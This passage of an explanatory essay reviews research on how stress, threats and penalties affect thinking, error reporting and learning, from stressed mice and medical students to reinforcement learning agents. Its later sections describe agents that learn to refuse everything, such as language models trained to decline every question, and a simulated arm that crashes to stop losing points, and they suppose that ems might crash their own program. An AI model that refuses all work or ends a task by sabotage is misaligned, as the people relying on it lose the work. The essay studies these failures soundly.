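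Giovanniello, Paredes and colleagues found much the same in mice of both sexes after only 14 days of milder stress (*A dual-pathway architecture for stress to disrupt agency and promote habit*, 2025). Each day the mice had two of six unpleasant experiences, such as damp bedding, a tilted cage, loud noise or a few shocks. The stress did not make them obviously anxious or depressed on standard tests. A day after the stress ended, they began learning to press a lever for pellets and learned as well as unstressed mice.

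The experimenters then let each mouse fill up either on the pellets it had been earning or on a different kind, and counted its presses during five minutes without any reward. They calculated

devaluation index = D / (V + D),

where D is the number of presses when the mouse was full of its usual pellets and V is the number when it was full of the other kind. A mouse that pressed 5 times in the first case and 15 in the second would score 0.25, and one that ignored the value of the food would score 0.5. The 25 stressed mice scored higher than the 22 unstressed ones, with a d of about 0.87.

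In a second experiment, a press earned a pellet 10% of the time. The mice then began to get pellets just as often without pressing, so pressing no longer made a pellet more likely. In a test the next day, unstressed mice pressed less and stressed mice did not, though each group had only seven or eight animals.

During training, the stressed mice's lever-press counts looked normal. The harm appeared when pressing stopped being useful. Rui Costa, one of the researchers on the 2009 experiments, told Akst that relying on habit could even be an advantage under chronic stress because it takes less mental effort, which might be true in a job that never changes.

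Giovanniello and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. In unstressed mice, a pathway from one part of the amygdala, a region that responds to emotionally important events, became active whenever a press earned food. In stressed mice it did not, and a pathway from another part of the amygdala gradually became active instead. Blocking the first pathway while unstressed mice collected their food made them later ignore the food's value too. Stimulating that pathway in stressed mice restored their flexibility.

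### Nerve branches and recovery

Nerve cells receive signals through branches covered in tiny bumps called spines. Liston, McEwen and Casey (2009) report in *Psychosocial Stress Reversibly Disrupts Prefrontal Processing and Attentional Control* that repeatedly restraining rats for three weeks can thin the branches and spines in the medial prefrontal cortex and cut the inputs to some cells by up to a third. Restrained rats also got worse at shifting attention from one kind of cue to another, but not at a comparably difficult task that does not depend on this region. Cerqueira, Mailliet and colleagues (2007) found in *The Prefrontal Cortex as a Key Target of the Maladaptive Response* that chronic stress shrank parts of the prefrontal cortex in rats, made its connection with the hippocampus less able to change, and severely disrupted working memory and flexibility.

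"Damage" is a misleading word for much of what prolonged stress does to the brain, because the changes include growth and can reverse. Dias-Ferreira and colleagues found that regions supporting goal-directed action shrank while a region supporting habit grew. Liston and colleagues report that the effects on rats' prefrontal cells disappeared within four weeks of the stress ending, and *Chronic stress dials the brain from adaptive to habitual behaviors* (2009) adds that the habit-bound rats behaved normally again after a four-week break.

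Some animals adapt while the stress continues. *Effects of the chronic restraint stress duration on spatial learning and behaviors*, a master's dissertation, found that restraint did not affect how well rats learned a maze. Shorter periods of restraint made the rats more anxious, but this effect disappeared with longer periods. It is not clear why some stressed animals adapt and others get worse.

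Chronic stress does more than make animals cautious. *Chronic Stress Alters Striosome-Circuit Dynamics, Leading to Aberrant Decision-Making* (2017) found that stressed rodents chose options with a large reward and a large drawback much more often than unstressed rodents did. *Chronic stress enhances threat responding and impacts fear extinction* reports that stress can also strengthen later fear and spread it to new places. A worker punished on one project might then be afraid on the next, even under a kinder boss.

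None of these animals could prevent the stress by working well. Dias-Ferreira and colleagues made it unpredictable so that the rats could not protect themselves by controlling it. Ems that could meet their quotas may therefore be harmed less than these results suggest.

### Medical students before and after an examination

An examination is closer to Caplan's scheme, because students can reduce the risk of failure by studying. Liston and colleagues tested 20 medical students who had spent about four weeks preparing for a major exam, and compared them with 20 less stressed people of similar age, sex and occupation. Each person saw two moving patterns, one red and one green. A letter signalled whether to choose by colour or by direction of movement, and the researchers measured the switch cost, which is the delay after the rule changes.

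This cost was higher in the stressed students (p = 0.04). The difference was about 0.66 standard deviations (d), but with so few people the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice that. The stressed students did as well as the others at reversing a response they had just been making, and they were not significantly slower overall. Their brain scans showed weaker coordination between the prefrontal cortex and several other regions involved in attention.

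A month after the examination, the two groups no longer differed in switching, and most of the differences in the scans had disappeared. This is evidence that the stressed students had not always been worse at switching. The researchers excluded students who still reported high stress at the second test, so the study suggests that people recover when their stress ends, but not that their stress will end when the examination does. An em under permanent threat would have no period after the stress in which to recover.

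Chronic stress may reduce motivation while leaving some kinds of mental control intact. *Reduced Hedonic Valuation of Rewards and Unaffected Cognitive Regulation in Chronic Stress* found that chronically stressed people valued rewards less, but could still regulate their choices by thinking about them. If threats have the same effect, an owner who uses them might find that bonuses work less well.

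### Burnout

Burnout is a state of exhaustion and detachment that can follow long periods of stress at work. A systematic review cited in *Cognitive Impairments in Occupational Burnout* linked burnout to worse performance on objective tests of executive functions, attention and memory. The evidence is less consistent for people who are burned out but still working and have no diagnosis. *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* cites four studies that found an impairment, two that found none and one that found an improvement. It also notes that researchers have tested executive functions more than other abilities, so they have had more chances to find a problem there.

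The mental effects of burnout may last much longer than the medical students' difficulties did. According to *Burnout and Cognitive Performance*, people still complain of mental fatigue three years after a diagnosis. But such complaints don't always match test results. *Cognitive Impairments in Occupational Burnout* describes a study in which people under long-term stress rated their own memory as worse than other people rated theirs, but did equally well on tests of memory and verbal fluency.

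Poor concentration may also contribute to burnout. *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout* points out that employees with weaker executive functions may struggle to stay focused and manage their time, which could exhaust them and impair their thinking further. If so, comparing burned-out employees with healthy ones would overstate how much stress harms thinking.

### Does trauma shrink the hippocampus?

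The same problem affects research on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people have severe, lasting symptoms after events such as combat. Many studies have found that people with PTSD have a smaller hippocampus, which some researchers took as a sign that stress had damaged it. But as *The brain at war* explains, scans that begin after the trauma cannot show whether the hippocampus was already smaller beforehand.

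Gilbertson, Shenton and colleagues studied pairs of identical male twins in which only one brother had seen combat, in Vietnam (*Smaller hippocampal volume predicts pathologic vulnerability to psychological trauma*, 2002). If combat or PTSD shrinks the hippocampus, a veteran with PTSD should have a smaller one than his twin, but if a small hippocampus makes people more vulnerable to PTSD, both brothers should have one.

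| Average volume of the hippocampus | Brother who fought | Twin who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran had severe PTSD (12 pairs) | 6.66 ml | 6.75 ml |
| Veteran never had PTSD (23 pairs) | 7.41 ml | 7.25 ml |

Veterans with severe PTSD had a hippocampus about 10% smaller than other veterans', but their twins, who had never been in combat, also had a small hippocampus. Among the veterans with PTSD, those with worse symptoms tended to have twins with a smaller hippocampus (r = −0.70). Veterans who had seen heavier combat did not have a significantly smaller hippocampus.

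This is strong evidence that a small hippocampus can come before trauma, but weaker evidence that trauma does no damage. With 12 pairs, the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 9% in the veterans with severe PTSD compared with their twins. The groups differed only when the researchers left out the milder cases of PTSD. Since twins usually grow up together, the cause could lie in their childhood as well as their genes.

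Later research supports the idea of vulnerability but does not rule out damage. *Neuroimaging Correlates of Resilience to Traumatic Events* reports that the same group confirmed its findings. In *Hippocampal volume and volume asymmetry prospectively predict PTSD symptom emergence*, Cobb, Rubin and colleagues (2023) scanned 107 American soldiers before they went to Iraq and found that the size of the hippocampus predicted later symptoms. But *The relationship between Hippocampal asymmetry and working memory processing in combat-related PTSD*, another study of identical twins, attributes differences in the hippocampus to both vulnerability and trauma. The 10% gap therefore does not measure what trauma does to a brain, let alone what an ordinary harsh boss would do.

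### Skills from adversity

Some psychologists propose that a hard childhood improves certain skills while impairing others. In this "hidden talents" model, children develop the abilities most useful where they live. A child in a violent home, for example, benefits from noticing quickly when an adult is getting angry. Some studies have found that children exposed to a lot of violence recognise angry faces faster and more accurately than other children.

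*Linking deprivation in early childhood with academic performance in middle adolescence* describes two more examples. Young Nigerians who lived in institutions or foster families did better than others on a working memory task, and about as well on tests of switching and inhibition. In an American study of 201 mothers and children, harsher conditions at age two predicted worse visual problem-solving at age four, but better problem-solving when there was a reward. *Modality Matters* reports that some memory skills were intact and others enhanced in children from high-stress environments.

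*Math items about real-world content lower test-scores of students* concludes that the evidence for most hidden talents is limited and usually mixed, which makes it weaker than these examples suggest. The paper also found that students from poorer families scored lower on maths questions about real-world content, which is a reason to doubt that familiar material will reveal such talents.

Even if the talents are real, they would be of little use to Caplan's owner. They develop over childhood, and there is no evidence in this research that threatening an adult programmer would produce them. Spotting an angry face quickly might also help a worker deal with the boss more than it helps with the work.

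### Which harms need a body?

A mind without hormones or nerve cells could not have too much cortisol or lose nerve branches that take weeks to regrow. An em might have all these problems, because a faithful copy of a brain might have to include its stress system. Its owner could try to switch that system off, or could restart the em from a copy saved before the stress began. Restarting would remove months of strain, but also everything the em had learned since, which would be a heavy loss in the middle of a long project.

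Other harms involve learning and could occur in other kinds of minds. Any learner that stores what to do but not why may keep doing it after the reason is gone. Unstressed animals also do this after enough practice. Stress made the mice do it sooner by changing two brain pathways, and a mind without equivalent pathways would not necessarily respond to threats in the same way. Fear that spreads from one situation to others also depends partly on learning, so removing the hormones might not remove it.

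## What does fear do to groups that need to report mistakes?

Even when fear doesn't impair a worker's thinking, it may lead them to hide a mistake, and then nobody else can correct it. The best-known evidence comes from a hospital study whose results were the opposite of what the researcher expected.

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight units in two hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. The rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. They found more errors in units that thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching (r = 0.74). Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, had predicted that well-led groups of nurses would make fewer errors.

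The link grew slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it. She concluded that the better-led units were hiding fewer of their errors. Errors that investigators learned of only through reports were closely linked to good coaching (r = 0.79). For errors that also appeared in the charts, the link was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.31). A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in one of the punitive units said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake.

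With only eight units, the true correlation with coaching could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson also accepted that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that became known, so the study does not show that the open units were safer for patients. But a hospital director who punished the units with the most recorded errors might well have punished the units that were most open about their errors.

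### Psychological safety

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined psychological safety as a group's shared belief that members can speak up or admit mistakes without being punished. She distinguished it from careless permissiveness and from group closeness, since people in a close-knit group may be unwilling to disagree.

Edmondson surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at a company that made office furniture. They rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." They also described how often their team asked for feedback, discussed errors and looked for better ways to work, which she called learning behaviour. Managers who received each team's work separately rated the team's performance.

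Teams with more psychological safety reported much more learning behaviour (r = 0.80). The correlation was still 0.60 when outsiders rated the learning. Teams that reported more learning also got better performance ratings from outsiders (r = 0.52), and psychological safety had no significant link with performance once Edmondson controlled for learning. This fits her view that safety helps teams perform by letting people learn. However, a team's success may also make its members feel safer, and a survey like this cannot rule that out.

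### Why punishment hides mistakes

Punishing someone for a mistake they reported also punishes them for reporting it. It may discourage reporting more than it discourages mistakes, because punishment works best when it comes immediately, and the mistake may have happened weeks before the report.

Suppose a programmer notices a fault in her own work, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover it. She will be fined $1,000 if she reports the fault or if it is discovered. Keeping quiet therefore costs her an average of 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, which is 80% less than the $1,000 she would lose by reporting it.

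Her employer loses the chance to correct the fault. If a fault costs $500 to fix early and $10,000 if nobody finds it, then a reported fault costs the employer $500, while a hidden one costs on average

(0.2 × $500) + (0.8 × $10,000) = $8,100.

If the fines make everyone hide their faults, they would have to prevent about 94% of faults to do as well as a policy of no fines and full reporting.

An owner could respond by punishing concealment more severely. A worker who cares only about the expected penalty will report a mistake if

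penalty for a reported mistake < q × penalty for a hidden one,

where q is the probability that someone discovers the hidden mistake. With q at 0.2, the penalty for hiding a mistake must be more than five times the penalty for reporting it. If q is 0.02, it must be more than fifty times as large. Torture might be terrible enough, but the owner would also need to know who had hidden a mistake and who had never noticed it. Punishing both would mean torturing honest workers for oversights. Sparing anyone who might not have noticed would give workers a reason not to check their own work.

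Caplan's owner could raise q by having several copies of an em check one another. This would work less well than using different people, because copies are likely to overlook the same faults.

### What surveys of workers show

In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 samples. They corrected the correlations for measurement error in the questionnaires, so the reported correlations are somewhat larger than the raw ones.

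| Linked to psychological safety | Correlation, individuals | Correlation, groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The links with learning and sharing information are strong, which fits the argument about hidden mistakes. The link with performance is much less certain. Among individuals, the correlation was 0.40 when someone judged the performance but only 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as course results. It was also 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, so journals may have favored stronger results. Only 13% of correlations came from studies that took the two measurements from different sources. In the rest, someone in a good mood could have rated both the team's safety and its work too highly.

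A later review, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, covered 217 studies, all of which asked people how they felt instead of observing what they did.

Psychological safety appears to matter most in complex work. Sanner and Bunderson (2015), in *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, combined 51 studies of 3,687 teams and found that safety had corrected correlations of 0.58 with learning and 0.32 with performance. They used official job descriptions to score how much complexity, creativity and interpretation each team's work involved. The correlation with performance was between 0.36 and 0.40 for work that scored above the median of all occupations, and between 0.15 and 0.27 for work that scored below it. This supports Hanson's claim that threats suit routine work better than complex work, though the study measured safety rather than threats. The usual averages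 probably exaggerate the benefit in ordinary jobs, because researchers have mostly studied teams whose work is unusually complex and creative.

*The Power of Team Learning*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises a newer meta-analysis of what helps teams learn. It found that psychological safety and a team's confidence in its own abilities were among the strongest influences.

Research on abusive supervision comes closer to fear. Abusive supervision means persistent hostility from a boss, such as shouting at people or humiliating them, but not physical violence. In 2013 Birgit Schyns and Jan Schilling combined studies of destructive leadership, a category that includes abusive supervision. People with destructive leaders performed somewhat worse (r = −0.20) and did more deliberate harm at work, such as stealing or working slowly on purpose (r = 0.38). The second result fits Hanson's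 warning about hidden sabotage. But some bosses may become hostile because their staff perform badly or steal, and people who resent their boss may rate him or her as more abusive.

### Experiments on rudeness

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a brutal boss for a year, so they have used brief rudeness instead, which they can assign at random.

In *Does Rudeness Really Matter?*, Porath and Erez (2007) asked students to solve anagrams and think of uses for a brick. In the first experiment, the experimenter insulted students at the university. Students who heard the insults solved 33% fewer anagrams and thought of 39% fewer uses than students who did not. In the second, a professor snapped at students on their way to the session, and they did 61% worse on the anagrams and thought of 58% fewer uses. In the third, imagining a rude incident made people do worse. In *Overlooked but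 not untouched*, Porath and Erez (2009) reported that watching someone else being treated rudely also impaired performance, though less so if the victim was a competitor.

These effects are surprisingly large for a single remark. Some students may have been too annoyed to try hard for a rude experimenter, but this is less likely in the second experiment, where the rude professor seemed to have nothing to do with the study.

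In *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015), 24 teams of doctors and nurses from neonatal intensive care units treated a simulated premature baby whose condition suddenly got worse because of a bowel disease. A foreign expert who was supposedly observing them made mildly rude comments unrelated to their work to a random half of the teams, and neutral comments to the rest. Judges who did not know which teams had heard the rude comments rated the team members from recordings. Members of the teams that heard rude comments averaged 2.6 for diagnosis and 2.8 for carrying out procedures, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the others.

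Rudeness alone explained about 12% of the variation in these scores. A model that also included how much people shared information and asked for help explained 52% of the variation for diagnosis and 43% for procedures. Riskin and colleagues concluded that rudeness harmed diagnosis because people shared less information, and harmed procedures because they asked for less help. This is plausible, but the same judges scored the teamwork and the medical care, so a judge who saw a team do badly may have marked down its teamwork too.

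*Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017) repeated the test with 39 teams, this time with the baby's mother being rude. The insulted teams again gave worse treatment, scoring 3.81 compared with 4.31. Training people beforehand to be less sensitive to signs of anger prevented most of the harm, but writing about the incident afterwards did not help. Five further studies in Gale, Erez and colleagues' *Rudeness and Team Performance* found that rudeness harms teams, but several of the researchers had worked on the earlier experiments.

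A separate group provided better confirmation in 2019, when Daniel Katz and colleagues had 76 trainee anaesthetists deal with severe bleeding in a simulated operation, alongside a surgeon who was either polite or rude. About 91% of those with the polite surgeon reached the expected standard, compared with 64% of those with the rude one.

The experiments are good evidence that hostility can harm skilled work within minutes, even without any threat of punishment. They are weaker evidence about covering up mistakes, because no participant had to choose between admitting an error and hiding it.

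### Reporting without punishment

Aviation has the oldest large system for encouraging people to report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, the same misunderstanding had nearly caused a crew from another airline to crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. After the crash, the American regulator asked pilots to report such incidents, but many were reluctant to confess to the organisation that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

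NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports before sharing what it learns. A pilot who broke a rule and reports the incident within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the regulator has found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. This gives pilots a good reason to report honest mistakes without giving reckless pilots much protection.

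Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that protected aviation staff who reported their mistakes, except in cases of gross negligence or substance abuse, and made failing to report an offence punishable by a fine. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law introduced the immunity and the fines together, so the increase does not show which of them caused it. The Danish system can use the threat of punishment to encourage reporting because it does not also punish the reported mistakes.

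More reports do not necessarily mean safer flights. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, and no comparable country had those improvements without the reporting system.

Hospitals have copied the idea with less success. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at a Boston hospital in which independent reviewers found about a thousand medication errors for every one that staff had reported. Fear is only part of the reason. Anita Tucker and Edmondson studied nurses in nine hospitals known for good nursing and recorded what they did when something went wrong. Most of the failures were problems such as missing supplies, which are less embarrassing to report than one's own errors. Even so, the nurses told someone who might prevent a repeat only 7% of the time. They usually found a quick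 fix and moved on, because they had little time and thought it rude to bother busy colleagues. An employer would need to give people time to report as well as remove the fear.

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, looked for evidence that psychological safety protects patients. They found only nine studies with objective measures, such as infections or recorded errors. Five found a significant relationship, but the results were inconsistent. Among 318 hospital employees, more psychological safety went with fewer reported errors, the reverse of Edmondson's result. In a cancer department, doctors felt safest of all the staff but used the reporting system less than colleagues who felt less safe. Another study found no significant link between psychological safety and several kinds of infection.

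Montgomery and colleagues draw no clear conclusion, partly because either an honest team or a careless one can produce many reports. To tell which, a hospital needs a count of errors that does not depend on anyone's honesty. Kim Adcock, a radiology chief at the health company Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, used years of patient records to work out how often each doctor had missed a tumour in breast scans. Even experts miss 10–15% of tumours, so a single miss is weak evidence about a doctor's skill, but a pattern over years can reveal a problem. Adcock showed the doctors their results and let them re-examine the scans they had misread.

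### Can people feel too safe?

If nobody ever suffers for poor work, some people may stop trying. Deng, Leung and colleagues (2019), in *Slacking Off in Comfort*, argue that psychological safety reduces fear of failure, which helps people speak up and learn, but also reduces their motivation to work. They measured motivation by asking people about the time they put in, with statements such as "I'm always the first to arrive and the last to leave", but someone who goes home on time may work just as well. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower motivation to weaker accountability, which they did not measure.

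Psychological safety can also make it easier to suggest something dishonest. In a 2011 study by Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis, teams whose members judged actions mainly by their results were more likely to cheat when they felt safe with one another.

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) make the strongest claim against maximising psychological safety. In *The limits of psychological safety*, they report that very high levels of it can harm routine work, and that holding a group jointly responsible for its results can prevent this. Their five studies used supervisors' ratings of office workers and nurses, and sales and service scores from a chain of shops. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli gives the example of a nurse, who should follow the same protocol every time she or he gives a drug rather than experiment.

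A website for people who promote psychological safety published a detailed criticism of *The Limits of Psychological Safety*. The website has an obvious interest in the answer. Its first main objection is that, in the three studies where it is possible to tell, performance began to fall only among the 3% of people or groups who felt safest, and the paper reported no test of whether this fall could be due to chance. The second is that the researchers assumed the work was routine without measuring how routine it was. According to the website, the study of shops is the most convincing of the five because its performance measures came from outside the shops. In that study, shops with more psychological safety had worse service and lower sales per hour where accountability was low.

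Even if Eldor and colleagues are right, their results do not support using fear. Cappelli himself says that a constant threat of ridicule harms performance even in routine jobs, and that nobody should be mocked or threatened at work. He wants managers to be able to give a bad review when someone deserves one. Edmondson, too, warned in 1999 that discussing and experimenting take time and might make teams less efficient at repetitive tasks that need little improvement.

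## Do large penalties make artificial learners too cautious?

A learner can become too cautious without feeling fear. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called rewards. It has no stress hormones or resentment, yet a penalty can stop it from trying anything new. This caution comes from how the agent learns, so digital workers could develop it too, even if they are nothing like a human brain.

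### What a negative reward means

At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, which can be positive, negative or zero. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy takes later rewards into account, so many agents learn to estimate value, the total reward they can expect from now on. Later rewards usually count for less:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward ten steps later counts for about 60% as much as the same reward now.

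Suppose that a task never ends, and that its designer adds the same number, c, to the reward at every step. Every value then changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

If c is −10 and γ is 0.95, every value falls by 200. Two actions that were worth 30 and 25 are now worth −170 and −175. The first is still better by 5, so the best policy does not change. An agent that receives only penalties may therefore behave exactly like one that receives only rewards.

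Some methods of training language models ignore the sign of the reward altogether. In one that Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, describe, the model answers each question several times, and the training program compares the answers:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The scores are the same if right answers get 0 and wrong ones get −1.

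An agent does not feel a penalty just because the number is negative. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot hand with what they called a "pain" signal. Their program calculated it from the force on the hand's sensors, so that a sudden increase of 1 newton cost 0.12 points and one of 4 newtons cost 3.93. This arithmetic could run on a pocket calculator. Whether some agent could suffer is a question about what else goes on inside it. (A threat in a prompt is different again, because the model reads it instead of being trained on it.)

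### When it pays to quit

A constant penalty at each step can change the best policy if the agent can end the task early. Suppose a task takes ten steps and gives 5 points at the end, but the agent can quit immediately with 0 points. Ignoring discounting, finishing is worth 5 points. If each step subtracts 1 point, finishing is worth −5, and the agent should quit. A constant bonus has the opposite effect, because the agent collects more points by putting off finishing.

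This may explain a strange result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal without hitting any pillars. In early trials, a collision ended the attempt, and one version of the arm ended up colliding every time. In the final design, the arm lost points at every step, partly for its distance from the goal. If the early trials used similar penalties, crashing would have been the quickest way to stop losing points. The final design let the arm pass through the pillars and took away points for every step it spent inside one.

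Caplan's ems cannot quit, but they would have a similar incentive if they found a way to crash their own program.

### When caution is the best policy

An agent that refuses to try something new may be making the right choice. Suppose that it has 20 rounds and a safe action that always pays 1. There is also a new action, which has a 20% chance of being a good one that pays 3 every round. Otherwise it costs L once, and the agent goes back to the safe action for the other 19 rounds. Always playing safe earns 20. Trying the new action earns on average

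(0.2 × 60) + (0.8 × (19 − L)) = 27.2 − 0.8L,

which is more than 20 only if L is below 9. If L is 10, an agent that never tries the new action is behaving perfectly, even though one time in five it misses 40 extra points.

With more time to use a discovery, the agent should accept a bigger risk. Over 100 rounds, trying the new action increases average reward as long as L is below 49. Sharing discoveries also justifies a bigger risk. If one of ten copies tries the action first, and the others adopt it only if it works, the group gains on average over 20 rounds as long as L is below 94.5. But a copy that maximizes only its own reward will still avoid the action if L is above 9. So if L is a punishment the owner chose, and not real damage, setting it at 20 would make the owner miss discoveries that the whole group could have used.

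The discount factor (γ) also affects how cautious an agent should be. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) describes an agent that had to walk past a cliff in occasional gusts of wind. Whatever the value of γ, the agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling. With a low γ, the best route was long and stayed well away from the cliff, because the distant goal was worth little compared with the danger nearby. With a high γ, the best route was shorter and riskier.

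### A small penalty that stopped exploration

Caution is a failure when it keeps an agent from discovering that trying something new would earn more reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) produced this failure with a very small penalty in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. In their MysteryPath game, an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent can find its way by testing squares and remembering the results. The agent has 128 steps to reach the goal, which earns 1 point.

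The researchers then deducted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, so an agent that stepped off 128 times would lose only 1 point. According to the researchers, the best policy stayed the same. They trained six kinds of neural network, ten times each, and measured how often the agents reached the goal. In some versions, they added one of two novelty bonuses, E3B or NovelD, which give a small extra reward for seeing something new.

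| Network | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| Network without memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The penalised agents kept wandering at random until their 128 steps ran out, rather than freezing, but they stayed on squares that they had found carried no penalty. For most of training, they typically never stepped off the path, so they never learned where it led.

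Either bonus got the networks with memory exploring again, even when it was smaller than the penalty. E3B added about 2.6 times as much reward per step as the penalty removed, and NovelD added only 0.3 times as much, but GatedDeltaNet did equally well with both. Much of the improvement beyond the original scores came from the bonuses themselves, since RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did about as well with a bonus and no penalty. The network without memory did not improve because it could not remember what it had found.

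A tiny reward did almost as much harm as the penalty. When agents received less than a thousandth of a point for returning to squares they already knew, the five networks with memory reached the goal only 2% to 7% of the time. In both versions, familiar squares looked slightly better than unfamiliar ones, so the agents settled there before discovering the much larger reward at the goal. A reward of 0.1 points for each step forward along the path worked much better, raising RetNet to 75% and GatedDeltaNet to 67% without any bonus. The agents could learn what to do from that reward, which animals often cannot learn from punishment alone.

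A similar penalty did not cause a collapse in a second game, in which agents had to remember an object and later choose the matching side of a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the game having no place where an agent could stay indefinitely without being penalized.

The robot hand failed in the same way as the agents in MysteryPath. Its task was to press a block, but it was penalized for impacts before it had ever earned the reward for pressing, so it learned to touch nothing. Huang and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for impacts whose penalty the hand had predicted badly. The hand then explored by touching things gently.

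Language models can become too cautious in a similar way. If a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for declining, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Declining some questions is therefore sensible, but *Abstention as an Action* (2026) shows that this kind of training can end with the model declining every question. Trainers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull and the learning signal both fade as the model becomes almost certain to decline, so neither gets it answering again.

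### Strict limits on danger

Penalties early in training can make an agent overestimate danger everywhere. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, put an agent on a small island, where stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the attempt. The agent came to rate all the squares about equally badly, even those far from the water, and ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When the researchers gave it the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal.

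They then built a version that learned how many steps it was from danger. In a driving simulator, adding this to one standard method raised the success rate from 9% to 47% and cut the total cost of collisions during training by about a quarter. Information about where the danger was made the agents safer and more useful, much as most players in the pirate game changed course once someone told them which planet to avoid.

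Many researchers on safe learning count dangerous events separately from rewards and set a limit on them. A limit of zero can stop an agent from learning a route that would be both safe and rewarding, even though such a limit seems natural when any accident would be a disaster. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain why with an example that can be pictured as a robot outside a room. The robot earns a reward for entering, and inside, one exit is always safe while the other sometimes causes an accident. The best policy is to enter and take the safe exit. But at first the robot sometimes picks the dangerous exit, so entering more often would mean more accidents, and a method that always cuts danger as fast as it can will never make the robot more likely to enter.

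Their method requires only 75% of the largest possible cut in danger at each update, which leaves the agent room to learn the safe exit. They compared it with ten other methods, with the limit on safety violations set to zero for all of them. In one task, a hopping robot had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. C-TRPO, one of the strict methods, never broke the limit but scored only 4.2 points, while the new method scored 860 and was just as safe. Strictness did not always do this much harm, since CPO, another strict method, scored 880 on the same task.

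On harder tasks, the cautious agents were safer. When a robot had to reach goals among many hazards, CPO scored −1.3 points and avoided every hazard in 86% of attempts. The new method scored 1.6 points but avoided every hazard in only 68%. An owner for whom one accident would be catastrophic might prefer CPO despite its negative score.

The harm a penalty does also depends on how difficult the task is. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained agents to collect health items and avoid poison in a version of the video game Doom. On the easiest level, subtracting the cost of poison from the reward cut that cost from 52 to 7, but the score for health items also fell, from 51 to 28. On the hardest level, an agent trained with the same rule avoided poison by collecting almost nothing, and scored 0.01, compared with 53 for an agent that ignored the poison.

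Agents did better on the hardest level if they had first learned on easier ones. With a limit on cost and the same total amount of training, starting on easier levels nearly tripled their score, from 6.65 to 18.82.

An agent's caution can also be temporary. Maps of one agent's movements on the easiest level show that it first took risks, then restricted its movements to get below the cost limit, and finally learned to collect many items safely. A simulated driver in *BXRL* (2026) also began by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and had a few more collisions, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. Someone who tested either agent halfway through training might have wrongly concluded that the penalties had made it permanently too cautious.

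### Penalties that speed up learning

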